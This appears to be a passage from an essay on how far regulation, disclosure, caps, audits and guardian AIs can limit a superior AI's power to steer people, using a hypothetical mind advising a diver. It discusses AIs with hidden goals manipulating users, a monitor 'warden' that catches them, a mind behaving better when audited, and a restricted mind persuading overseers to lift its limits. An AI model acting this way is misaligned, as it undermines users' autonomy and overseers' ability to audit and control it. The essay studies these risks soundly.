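Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, take their main rule from the philosopher John Rawls. This rule, the publicity principle, bans a government from choosing any policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend openly to its citizens. A government that breaks the rule risks serious embarrassment if people find out. More importantly, it fails to show its citizens the respect it owes them, because it steers them in ways it couldn't admit to.

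The principle would rule out some of what the mind might do to Ana. The mind could hardly tell a meeting of divers that it books vague scans because they scare a larger number of healthy people into resigning. It could more easily defend arranging for Ana to run into her old colleague, since someone who has left diving knows what leaving is like. But the principle requires only that the mind *could* defend this, so Ana might never hear the defence and would go on thinking they had met by chance.

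A bigger problem is the mind's skill at defending things. Publicity discourages bad policies because a minister usually struggles to defend them to an angry crowd. A superior persuader might win the crowd over, even on vague scans, and its success would be better evidence of its skill than of the scans' merit. The test would work better if someone else, such as an officer of the divers' union, described the practice in plain words to divers who don't take the mind's advice.

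### Announcing a policy and announcing each nudge

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) imagines a government that splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme to improve viewers' diets. Thaler and Sunstein object to subliminal messages even if the government announces them in advance. Bovens asks how such messages differ from the arrangement of food in a cafeteria, which also steers people who may not notice.

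Bovens distinguishes openness about a *type* of influence from openness about each *token*, or particular use of it. A government can announce that it uses subliminal pictures, but viewers still can't spot any one picture, so they can't tell whether it advertises the governing party. In a cafeteria, anyone who looks can see how the food is arranged. Bovens requires only that a watchful person could recognise each nudge and its purpose. He doesn't insist on a sign explaining why the fruit is where it is, because he thinks such techniques "work best in the dark". He also wants ordinary people to be able to spot nudges without depending on watchdogs with special equipment.

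The mind could easily disclose the types of influence it uses. It might tell Ana in June that it sometimes chooses when to raise a subject so that she will take it seriously. She could accept this and still not know in October which conversations it applied to.

Bovens's stricter rule would forbid the meeting with the colleague, which looked accidental. It would also forbid much more ordinary things, such as what the mind says to Ana about her children. She hears the remark, but she can't see the thousands of others the mind considered, or that it waited for a bad week at sea to make this one.

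The mind could comply by keeping a log of every attempt to influence Ana, with its reasons and the effect it expected. The log would be very useful to auditors, but Ana might face hundreds of entries a week, and even if she read them all, she might be just as easy to steer.

### Whether disclosure weakens a nudge

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested whether people resist a default they know about. Several hundred people, mostly well educated and about 50 years old on average, filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document people use to tell doctors which treatments they want when near death. On some forms, the answers already ticked favoured prolonging life, and on others they favoured comfort.

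Among people who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9 percent of those whose default was comfort chose it over treatments such as dialysis, compared with 30.2 percent of those with the other default, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points among people who were told beforehand that the form had defaults and that other participants had the opposite ones. The drop could be due to chance, but even if it is real, the warning removed less than half of the effect.

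The people who hadn't known about the defaults then learned of them and filled in a second form with nothing ticked, but the gap between them was still 11 points. So if the mind admitted in December that it had arranged the meeting with the colleague, and invited Ana to reconsider, she might well stick with a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.

Neither the defaults nor the warnings affected people's answers to a more general question about their goals. More than three-quarters preferred comfort to a longer life, whichever option was already ticked on the form.

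In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and invited them to donate some of it to a climate fund. The students gave €1.82 on average without a default and €2.95 with a default of €8. The average stayed about the same when students were also warned that the default might influence them (€3.04), told that its purpose was to encourage higher donations (€2.92), or told both (€2.85).

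The default clearly still worked on students who knew about it, but the experiment couldn't show that disclosure had no effect. The two groups who learned the default's purpose had only about 40 students each. Bruns and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between the default with and without the warning only if it was at least about €1.15, which is as large as the default's whole effect. If the warning had halved that effect, they could easily have missed it.

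In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) reviewed the experiments on whether disclosing a nudge makes it less effective and found that it almost never did. In one exception, the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62 to 50 percent. In several other experiments, at least one kind of disclosure made people more likely to go along with the nudge.

Michaelsen also gives reasons to be careful with these results. When researchers tested whether people understood a disclosure, often only about half did, even with simple multiple-choice questions. Most of the choices were hypothetical or had low stakes. The researcher also usually did the nudging, so participants may have read the disclosure as a hint about what the person paying them wanted. Ana would care far more about her career than these participants cared about 50 cents, so she might react more strongly to learning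 that somebody had steered her. But nobody seems to have tested disclosure on a decision that important.

### Labels and warnings on AI persuasion

Telling people that an AI is persuading them doesn't seem to help much either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone in the first group believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them.

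*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports more mixed findings. In one experiment it covers, people judged arguments less persuasive when these were labeled as written by an AI. But such ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changes people's minds, which is what Gallegos and colleagues measured.

The best test so far compares disclosing that a persuader is an AI with also disclosing its aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its aim.

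| What people saw | Average shift toward the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they had talked to an AI. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew this, including those who saw no label. Yet Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to disclose this same fact since 2 August 2026.

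Disclosing the aim worked much better, and requiring it imposes almost no burden. Suppose 5 of every 100 divers would resign without the conversation over dinner and 95 would resign after it. If disclosure halved that effect, as it did for the chatbot, 50 would resign.

I doubt that Ana would get this much protection. The people in the experiment learned that a stranger had orders to deceive them, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Ana would learn that an adviser who has cared about her for years thinks she should stop diving, and she might take that as a recommendation. The chatbot also wasn't told what people had read about it and couldn't adapt, whereas the mind would know exactly what Ana knew and choose its words accordingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

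A warning can also lower people's trust in an adviser without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side whatever they had done. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and thought it less objective than those who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to make up with the other person.

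Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling the warnings didn't change. Ana also feels understood by the mind, and she has better reason to feel that way.

### What EU law bans

The AI Act also bans some techniques outright. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains its conditions. All of them must hold:

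1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

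The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban aren't binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), but they show how the Commission reads the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. It can also apply when people know about a technique but can't resist it. That makes it stricter than a disclosure rule, because a company can't escape the ban just by announcing what it does.

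However, the guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that such persuasion may appeal to people's feelings as well as their reason, but must explain what the AI system is trying to do and how it works. The open and truthful conversation over dinner fits this description almost perfectly, and the number of divers who resign afterwards doesn't affect whether it fits.

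The mind would probably escape the ban even if it used a trick, because of the harm condition. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its severity, duration and reversibility matter. If the mind flashed subliminal pictures of accidents at Ana until she left for a safe job with similar pay, a court might well find no significant harm. If her employer's AI used subliminal pictures of coral reefs to keep her diving, and she was likely to get hurt, the same technique would be illegal. Ana loses control of her decision in both cases, but the ban covers that loss only when it leads to further harm.

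There are good reasons for a harm threshold. Regulators can't investigate every music app that matches songs to its listeners' moods. The guidelines allow one that also limits how much depressing music it recommends. But the threshold exempts most manipulators who are kind, and a rule protecting self-determination would need to cover them in particular.

Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use personal data fairly, which excludes uses that are misleading or that people wouldn't expect. If the mind searched Ana's messages to learn which colleague she would listen to, then staged a chance meeting with that colleague, it might break that rule without harming her in any other way. It could avoid this by telling her clearly how it used her messages.

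### What AI developers tell their models

AI companies also write their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits Claude from using techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise "bypass someone's rational agency". Claude may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also gives Claude a version of the publicity principle to apply to itself: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

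These rules have no harm threshold, so they would forbid a well-meant guilt trip as well as a cruel one. They would also forbid the mind from inventing a deadline to hurry Ana along. But the test of whether the mind would be comfortable disclosing its methods works best when it has something to be ashamed of. A mind that sincerely believes it is saving Ana's life might be comfortable disclosing nearly everything it does.

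Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views and should encourage people to think for themselves, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society. When someone wants to do something legal that endangers only them, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Ana's diving is close to such a case, though her children would also suffer if she died.

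OpenAI is blunter in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The December 2025 version forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by selectively emphasising points or leaving out viewpoints. It may say that a plan seems to conflict with the user's long-term interests, but should respect the user's decision.

Taken strictly, OpenAI's rule would forbid the mind's whole effort to get Ana off the boats. The mind could reply that it has no agenda of its own, because it wants only what is good for her. Ana would say that staying ashore is the mind's idea of what is good for her, not her own. The rule's wording doesn't settle the disagreement, because an adviser who cares about someone's interests must have some view of what they are.

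Rules that require balance also still allow steering. Suppose Ana asks whether she should sign up for another season, and the mind can think of three answers that are all true, cover both sides and leave the decision to her. The first would lead 35 of every 100 divers like her to quit, the second 60 and the third 85. An outside reader might find all three equally fair. If the mind picks the third because it wants Ana to quit, it breaks the rule against having an agenda, but the reader could learn its reason only from the mind's own records. If it picks the third because it thinks that answer is the clearest, it breaks no rule, even though the answer would still lead 85 of every 100 such divers to quit.

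Such rules protect people only if models follow them, but nearly all the models Jiang and colleagues tested pushed secret business goals on customers.

### A persuader that follows every rule

Suppose the mind follows these rules. In June it tells Ana that it hopes she will leave diving by spring, and explains why. It says only true things, gives her the reasons to stay, explains how it chose its words, and drops the subject whenever she asks. It would not be embarrassed if she published every conversation. She resigns in March, as do 95% of the divers it advises.

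People discussing superintelligence online have made a similar argument about much larger plans. They imagine a machine that needs humanity's uncoerced consent before it acts. It is forbidden to lie, even by omission, to threaten anyone, or to get anyone addicted to anything. They argue that it could still win approval for a plan that people would find horrifying if they heard it today. It might explain each alien idea with a clear analogy, or lead people to it through a long series of easy steps, each of which they would sincerely call natural and genuine.

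One participant accepted all this but questioned whether it condemns the plan, because people are sometimes horrified at first by things that turn out to be good. This is a fair point about whether the plan is good. But asking for consent was meant to let people decide that for themselves, and it does little to achieve this if the machine could have got their consent to almost any plan.

A rule could require the persuader to disclose where a series of steps is meant to lead before the first step is taken. If Ana knows in June that the mind sees the one-day rescue course as the first step toward her quitting diving, she can refuse the course for that reason. This is probably the most useful thing disclosure can do for her. Disclosure wouldn't help if the mind could also persuade her to accept that outcome.

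Rules on methods can still keep many people from acting on false beliefs. In the scan example, with 100 divers of whom 30 have damaged joints, all 100 resign if the mind may lie and they believe it. If it must report results truthfully but may choose the scan, 60 resign. If it must also offer the most accurate scan available, only the 30 with damaged joints resign. The rule against lying keeps 40 healthy divers from resigning over a false belief about their joints, and the rule about the best scan does the same for the other 30.

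Even someone who doubts that these rules are sufficient has good reason to want them, because they also protect people from minds that are less kind or less wise than they seem, and people can enforce them. For example, Ana could catch the mind in a lie by getting a second scan, but she would have trouble proving that it had been too persuasive.

But these rules work so well on the scan because joint damage is a matter of fact that an accurate test can detect. No test can determine whether a safe life ashore would be worth more to Ana than ten more years at sea. An honest persuader has far more room to sway people on questions like that, because so many true things bear on them and nobody can say which ones give the full picture. A regulator could read every conversation and confirm that the mind had followed every rule, but still not know whether an equally honest mind that loved the sea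 would have kept the same 95 divers on the boats.

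## Limits on how much a superior mind can steer

If a mind can follow every rule about methods and still talk 95 of 100 divers off the boats, regulators could try to limit its steering power directly. They could take away some of what makes it effective, such as its knowledge of each person, its speed or its control over how it presents a choice. Or they could measure how much it shifts people's choices and set a maximum.

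### A ban on individual tailoring

A ban on tailoring would require the mind to give the same answer to every diver who asked about signing up for another season, so it couldn't use what it knew about Ana to choose its words. In the breathing equipment example, a ban would cut resignations from 56 to 37.5 percent. But in the example with 20 presentations, it would remove less than a third of the nudger's gain, because most of that gain came from knowing the average diver.

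A ban would probably do even less to weaken present AI systems. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave people's personality scores and some facts about what they knew to an AI with a hidden goal, and its success did not improve significantly. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than both. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice every day for five days. How close people felt to the model depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had information about them. None of these systems had dealt with the same person for years, so a ban might matter more for the mind that advises Ana.

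Limiting tailoring makes the advice worse. Ana may have weaker lungs than other divers, and a good adviser should take that into account. Regulators could let the mind use facts about what is good for her but not facts about what persuades her. That rule would allow it to consider her lungs and forbid it to use her fear of disappointing it. But the rule doesn't settle whether the mind may mention her children, who are both a good reason to avoid danger and the subject most likely to move her. Ana also does some of the tailoring herself whenever she asks a question.

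A ban does have one benefit that these experiments don't measure. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people can't hold a nudger to account if everyone gets a different nudge. If one person sees a warning label on sugary drinks and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about in public. Koralus expects that people would instead get a general notice that their AI may contain nudges, which would be about as useful as a cookie banner. If every diver got the same answer about the next season, their union could read it and object.

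### Human speed and human length

Regulators could also limit AI to the length and speed of human messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in one experiment. The restricted AI tied with champion debaters, who still moved people by almost 10 points. AI at full speed moved them by about 14, so the limit removed roughly 30 percent of its effect. People thought the restricted AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but they found it more human.

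This limit would weaken a mind that persuades by saying a lot, as present systems seem to, but it would do less against one that chooses its words well. A mind allowed only 50 words could still use them for the remark about Ana's children. It could also spread its case over many evenings. At the slowed AI's rate of about 12 checkable claims per conversation, one conversation a day would add up to 4,380 claims in a year, so the limit would need to cover everything the mind says on a subject over several months.

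Limiting the AI's speed also limits how much information it gives, since AI at full speed made about three times as many claims. A patient who wants her scan explained properly shouldn't have to wait a minute and a half for every 50 words. A sensible limit would apply only to persuasion she hasn't asked for, and she could lift it by asking a question. The mind could then try to get her to ask, for example by mentioning that it has been reading about joints.

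### Presentations picked at random

Some American states rotate the order of candidates' names on ballots, so that no candidate always gets the advantage of coming first. Regulators could treat advice the same way. The three fair answers to Ana's question about another season lead 35, 60 and 85 of every 100 divers to quit. If the mind may choose among them, it can move the result by 50 percentage points. If a computer picks an answer at random, 60 quit on average, whatever the mind wants. The computer could also pick the dates on which the mind may raise the subject, so that the mind couldn't wait for a bad week at sea.

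Drawing an answer at random limits steering only if somebody else controls the list of answers. A mind that writes its own list could offer three answers that lead 80, 85 and 90 divers to quit, and the draw would make almost no difference. Drawing at random also lowers the quality of the answers people get. If one answer in a list of three leads fewer divers to quit because it is confusing, a third of the divers will get that answer.

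Randomising doesn't make any one diver harder to influence, either. Ana could still leave the boats because of which answer she drew. Nobody would have planned that, which matters to people who object to living by someone else's will. But it would be odd to say the draw gave her control over her career.

### A cap on how far choices may shift

The most direct limit would forbid a superior mind from moving anyone's chance of making a choice by more than, say, five percentage points from a baseline. Since it could push five points either way, its steering power over any one choice would be at most ten points, far too little to count as control.

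Small shifts add up, however. In the earlier example, Ana drifts out of diving if at least six of ten 50/50 choices go the mind's way. Without steering, there is a 38 percent chance of this. If the mind raises the chance of each choice going its way to 55 percent, as the cap allows, Ana's chance of drifting out rises to 50 percent.

Small effects also add up across people. Suppose ten million people are about to vote, and a candidate expects 49.4 percent of the vote against one rival. If a mind advises all of them and raises each person's chance of supporting the candidate by one percentage point, a fifth of what the cap allows, it adds about 100,000 votes and the candidate wins with 50.4 percent. If voters decide independently, chance would typically change the total by only a couple of thousand votes, so the mind has decided the election.

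Regulators could respond by capping how much the mind may influence a final outcome, such as whether Ana is still diving in five years, or by setting a much lower cap for votes. But they would have to choose which outcomes to count and, in Ana's case, wait five years to find out whether the mind had complied.

A strict cap would also block some of the best advice. If Ana's breathing equipment is about to fail, telling her so might raise the chance that she stays ashore from 5 percent to nearly 100. Regulators would have to exempt that warning. But if they exempted all true information, the mind could steer by choosing which true things to say. A narrower exemption might cover urgent dangers that someone independent can check.

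### Disputes about the baseline

A cap needs a baseline, meaning an estimate of what people would choose without steering. Regulators could measure it in several ways, and in this example each gives a different answer:

| What divers hear before deciding | Divers per 100 who quit | Range under a five-point cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 to 10 |
| The accident figures | 20 | 15 to 25 |
| A random selection of relevant facts | 35 | 30 to 40 |

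The choice of baseline matters more here than the size of the cap. The diving company would argue for silence as the baseline, and the mind would argue for the random facts, but neither is obviously neutral. Silence leaves divers with their existing beliefs, some of which may come from the company's advertisements.

Koralus thinks Sunstein exaggerates this problem when he says that choice architecture is inevitable. Psychologists have to work hard to find sizable framing effects, so people would probably make many choices in much the same way under a wide range of equivalent descriptions, any of which could serve as the baseline. That is a fair correction, but a cap is hardly needed where presentation makes no difference. The baseline is disputed in cases like Ana's, where presentation matters a lot.

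Computer scientists have met the same difficulty with recommender systems, the programs that pick which posts or videos people see. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose keeping changes in users' preferences close to changes that seem safe. One possible baseline is what the user liked at the start. Used alone, it would reward a system for keeping people's tastes fixed, though people normally change their minds. Another is how their tastes would change if they saw random content.

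In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender only to keep users engaged, and penalised another for moving away from these two baselines. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.5 to 5.3 on their scale, but it raised the value of users' choices, judged by what they had liked at the start, from about zero to 6.2. Random content also changed the simulated users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the engagement-seeking recommender.

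Users could instead choose their own baseline. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) suggest comparing what a platform shows someone with what they signed up to see, such as posts from people they follow. An auditor feeds invented users into both systems and tests whether the information in the two feeds differs enough that it could lead to different decisions. The auditor doesn't need to see the platform's code or anybody's private data. Cen and colleagues admit that a user who follows conspiracy theorists will still see conspiracy theories.

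Ana could similarly name her union's handbook as her baseline for advice about diving. This is probably the best answer for people who already know whom they trust. But she should choose the baseline before the mind starts advising her, or the mind could influence the standard that limits it. A mind that can tell invented users from real ones could also behave better during the audit than it does with real users.

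### Checking with an unnudged group

Auditors could test compliance with a randomised trial. They would let the mind advise half of a large group of divers, give the other half only the baseline presentation, and compare how many in each half quit. The difference would measure the mind's influence without anyone having to judge whether its words were fair.

By the usual statistical standards, auditors would need about 1,560 divers in each half of the trial to be reasonably sure of detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent, and about 39,000 to detect a one-point shift. There are enough voters for that, but ballots are secret, so auditors would have to rely on how people say they voted. No trial could show that the mind had kept to the cap with Ana in particular, because she makes the decision only once and nobody can observe what she would have done otherwise.

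Averages can also hide a lot of steering. If the mind makes half of the divers 20 points more likely to quit and the other half 20 points less likely, the average shift is zero. Auditors could require the mind to record beforehand whether it wants each diver to quit or stay, then compare advised and unadvised divers within each of those two groups. This would reveal the steering if the mind recorded its aims honestly.

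It is also hard to keep the nudge from reaching the comparison group. Divers talk to each other, so if half of them hear a brilliant case for leaving, the rest will soon hear a version of it, and the trial would then understate the mind's influence. Auditors could assign whole ports instead of individual divers to each group, but they would then need more divers.

Such audits could expose very private conversations. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to inspect private computers that might help. A digital inspector would have full access, report only whether it found a violation, and then discard its memories. Its code could be public, so everyone could check how it works.

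### Guardian AIs and early restrictions

Bostrom and Shulman also propose limits on people's exposure to extreme persuasion. People might have to use a special interface or a guardian AI when they deal with a system capable of it, or with surroundings that the system has heavily modified. The condition about surroundings would cover Ana's calendar, the meeting with her old colleague, and the dinner. An interface might show her the mind's advice as plain text, without the familiar voice, while a guardian would check the arguments and warn her about them.

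Wachowiak and colleagues tested a simple guardian they call a warden. It is a second AI that reads a person's conversation with the first and sends the person private notes about possible manipulation, but it can't block anything. In their study, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal of getting them to make a particular bad choice. Some of the people had a warden.

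The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent with it. The warden ran on an older and weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging because people may need protection from minds cleverer than any available guardian. The drop ranged from 45 percentage points in the investment task to a statistically uncertain 19 in the hiring task. Another tool did less well. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), people talked to an AI that used ten scripted manipulative moves in 28 messages, and they spotted the moves about equally well whichever version of the tool they had.

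The warden also made people 8.6 points less likely to take the choice the AI adviser was helping them toward when the adviser was honest. In the hiring task, it too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths for steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's existing fear of losses and treated honest advice about the best average return as suspicious. People still rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average. Even a weak guardian that only sends notes therefore has some power to steer people, and by this measure its influence would exceed a five-point cap.

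Ana's case is harder for a guardian because the mind isn't hiding anything, so a search for tricks at the dinner would find none. To help her, the guardian would have to identify the good reasons the mind had left out, which would require understanding her life about as well as the mind does. The guardian might then be a superior persuader itself, and if Ana always believed it, it would be steering her in the mind's place.

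Nobody fully knows how to keep the guardian itself from steering people. Keeping it weak and narrow would help, for example by letting it mark a claim as false or unsupported but never recommend a choice. Letting people choose among guardians from different makers might also help. Bostrom and Shulman warn that it is hard to verify that a sophisticated AI is honest, even when it is. They suggest that people who can't check for themselves might rely on chains of trust, in which each person trusts some expert who can verify some AI, and the verified AIs agree. This could work well for accident figures. But on whether Ana should value safety over the sea, several honest guardians might agree only because they all value safety more than she does, just as rival advisers might.

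Bostrom and Shulman would also restrict extreme persuasion until better defences exist. This is the simplest protection, since a mind that isn't allowed to talk to the public can't persuade it. But people would go without a very good adviser, and the mind may also lose something if it has interests of its own and would like to speak freely. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of speech may need adapting for such minds, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires can do with theirs.

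A restriction on extreme persuasion has to define the term. Linch finds it surprisingly hard to say how persuasive even current systems are. Someone must also decide when to lift the restriction, and they should do so without hearing from the restricted mind, because it could probably persuade them to lift it.

### Better rules for everyone

A mind could also help people without trying to steer each of them. In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superintelligence, warns that help from a much stronger mind might be so thorough that what happens to people no longer depends on their choices, or so reliable that they stop using their own strength.

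Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with an AI that wants a man to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. Although he seems to have done nearly all the work himself, the AI would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would do nothing. An AI that gave him a flat million and then left him alone would help him more but control him less, because anything he earned would add to the million. The first AI resembles the persistent mind, which makes sure that Ana leaves diving no matter what she decides tonight.

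Yudkowsky suggests improving the background rules of the world, keeping them stable and simple enough for people to understand, and otherwise leaving the world "free of meddling gods". He compares such rules to gravity. Gravity applies to every aeroplane without exception, so engineers learn how it works and use it. For divers, a superior mind might design breathing equipment that hardly ever fails and a rescue service that reaches every boat within minutes. These would be the same for everyone, and the mind would have no plan for any particular diver.

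Choosing rules is still a way to steer. A mind that could predict how many divers would quit under each set of rules could pick the set that made them all quit. But it would have much less control over which divers stayed than if it steered each one separately. By choosing among 1,000 sets of rules, it can bring about at most 1,000 different outcomes for a group of 100 divers. If it could steer each diver perfectly, it could choose any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of who stays and who leaves.

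One reader of *Free to Optimize* worried that the improved rules might be so complicated that people would effectively live under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. Another reader pointed out that people despair if life is too painful, and wanted to be able to rest somewhere easier now and then. A third liked the idea of improving the rules because, from experience with government, fixed unemployment benefits seemed better than an official who decides what each person deserves and tries to improve them.

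### Skills and questions in place of nudges

Better rules don't help Ana with the decision itself. For that, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff recommend boosting, or improving people's own ability to decide. A nudge toward safety might put the accident figures in red at the top of a form. A boost would teach Ana to turn any percentage into a number of people, so that a risk of 0.5 percent a year becomes 5 divers in every 1,000. She can use that skill to check figures from both the mind and the company, and she keeps it after the teaching ends.

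Boosting takes time and effort, and people have to want it. It may also be too weak against a superior persuader, who can out-argue even highly skilled people. Some evidence about present systems is encouraging. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before an AI tried to change their views, and found that it helped protect them. Skills would help Ana most with claims she can check, and much less in deciding how much the sea is worth to her.

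Koralus proposes an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor, who has opinions but doesn't try to pass them on, and who makes sure students have faced the main questions before they settle on a view. A student can end up disagreeing with the tutor without either having failed. Koralus argues that when a question changes someone's mind, the change is their own if the question helped them reach a view they would keep after further questions, no matter who asked it. Someone who hurriedly orders the most popular dish on a delivery app for fear of missing out hasn't reached such a view, because they would order something else if they stopped to think.

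This would suit Ana well, since it gives her practice in reasoning about her own life. But questions can steer too, and Koralus admits that a sophist can look like a philosopher. Suppose there are 12 questions worth asking about her career and the mind asks four. It can choose among 495 sets, and it may know where each would lead her. If it has to ask all 12, it can still choose the order but can't leave out the awkward ones. Koralus wants users to own their AI systems and to draw the questions from communities they have chosen, so that other divers could add any the mind missed.

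### The harm that limits allow

A paternalist will object that all these limits allow harm that the mind could have prevented. Suppose diving eventually kills 50 of every 1,000 people who keep doing it. If the mind may persuade as well as it can, 950 of 1,000 divers quit and two or three of the rest die. Under a five-point cap with silence as the baseline, at most 100 quit and at least 45 of the rest die. The families of the more than 40 additional people who die under the cap might fairly ask what justifies it.

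Part of the reply is that limits on steering don't limit other kinds of help. If the mind's new equipment prevents four deaths in five, 9 of the 900 divers who keep diving under the cap will die instead of 45. The mind may also warn anyone whose equipment is about to fail, and restrain someone who, like Feinberg's man with the knife, isn't really choosing. Unlimited persuasion would still save eight or nine more lives, but the mind would have to talk another 850 people out of work they had chosen, about 100 for every life saved. It could also be wrong about many of them, and would have trouble finding out if nearly everyone agreed with it.

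Nine people still die under this reply, and Ana might be one of them. Someone who thinks any life is worth 100 careers will not accept it. People who value running their own lives already accept some deaths for that reason, such as when they let adults climb mountains. They could still set looser limits on steering where a mistake is fatal and few people care how they choose, as with seat belts, and very strict limits for votes, religion and careers. Someone would have to decide which choices belong in which group, preferably without the mind's advice.
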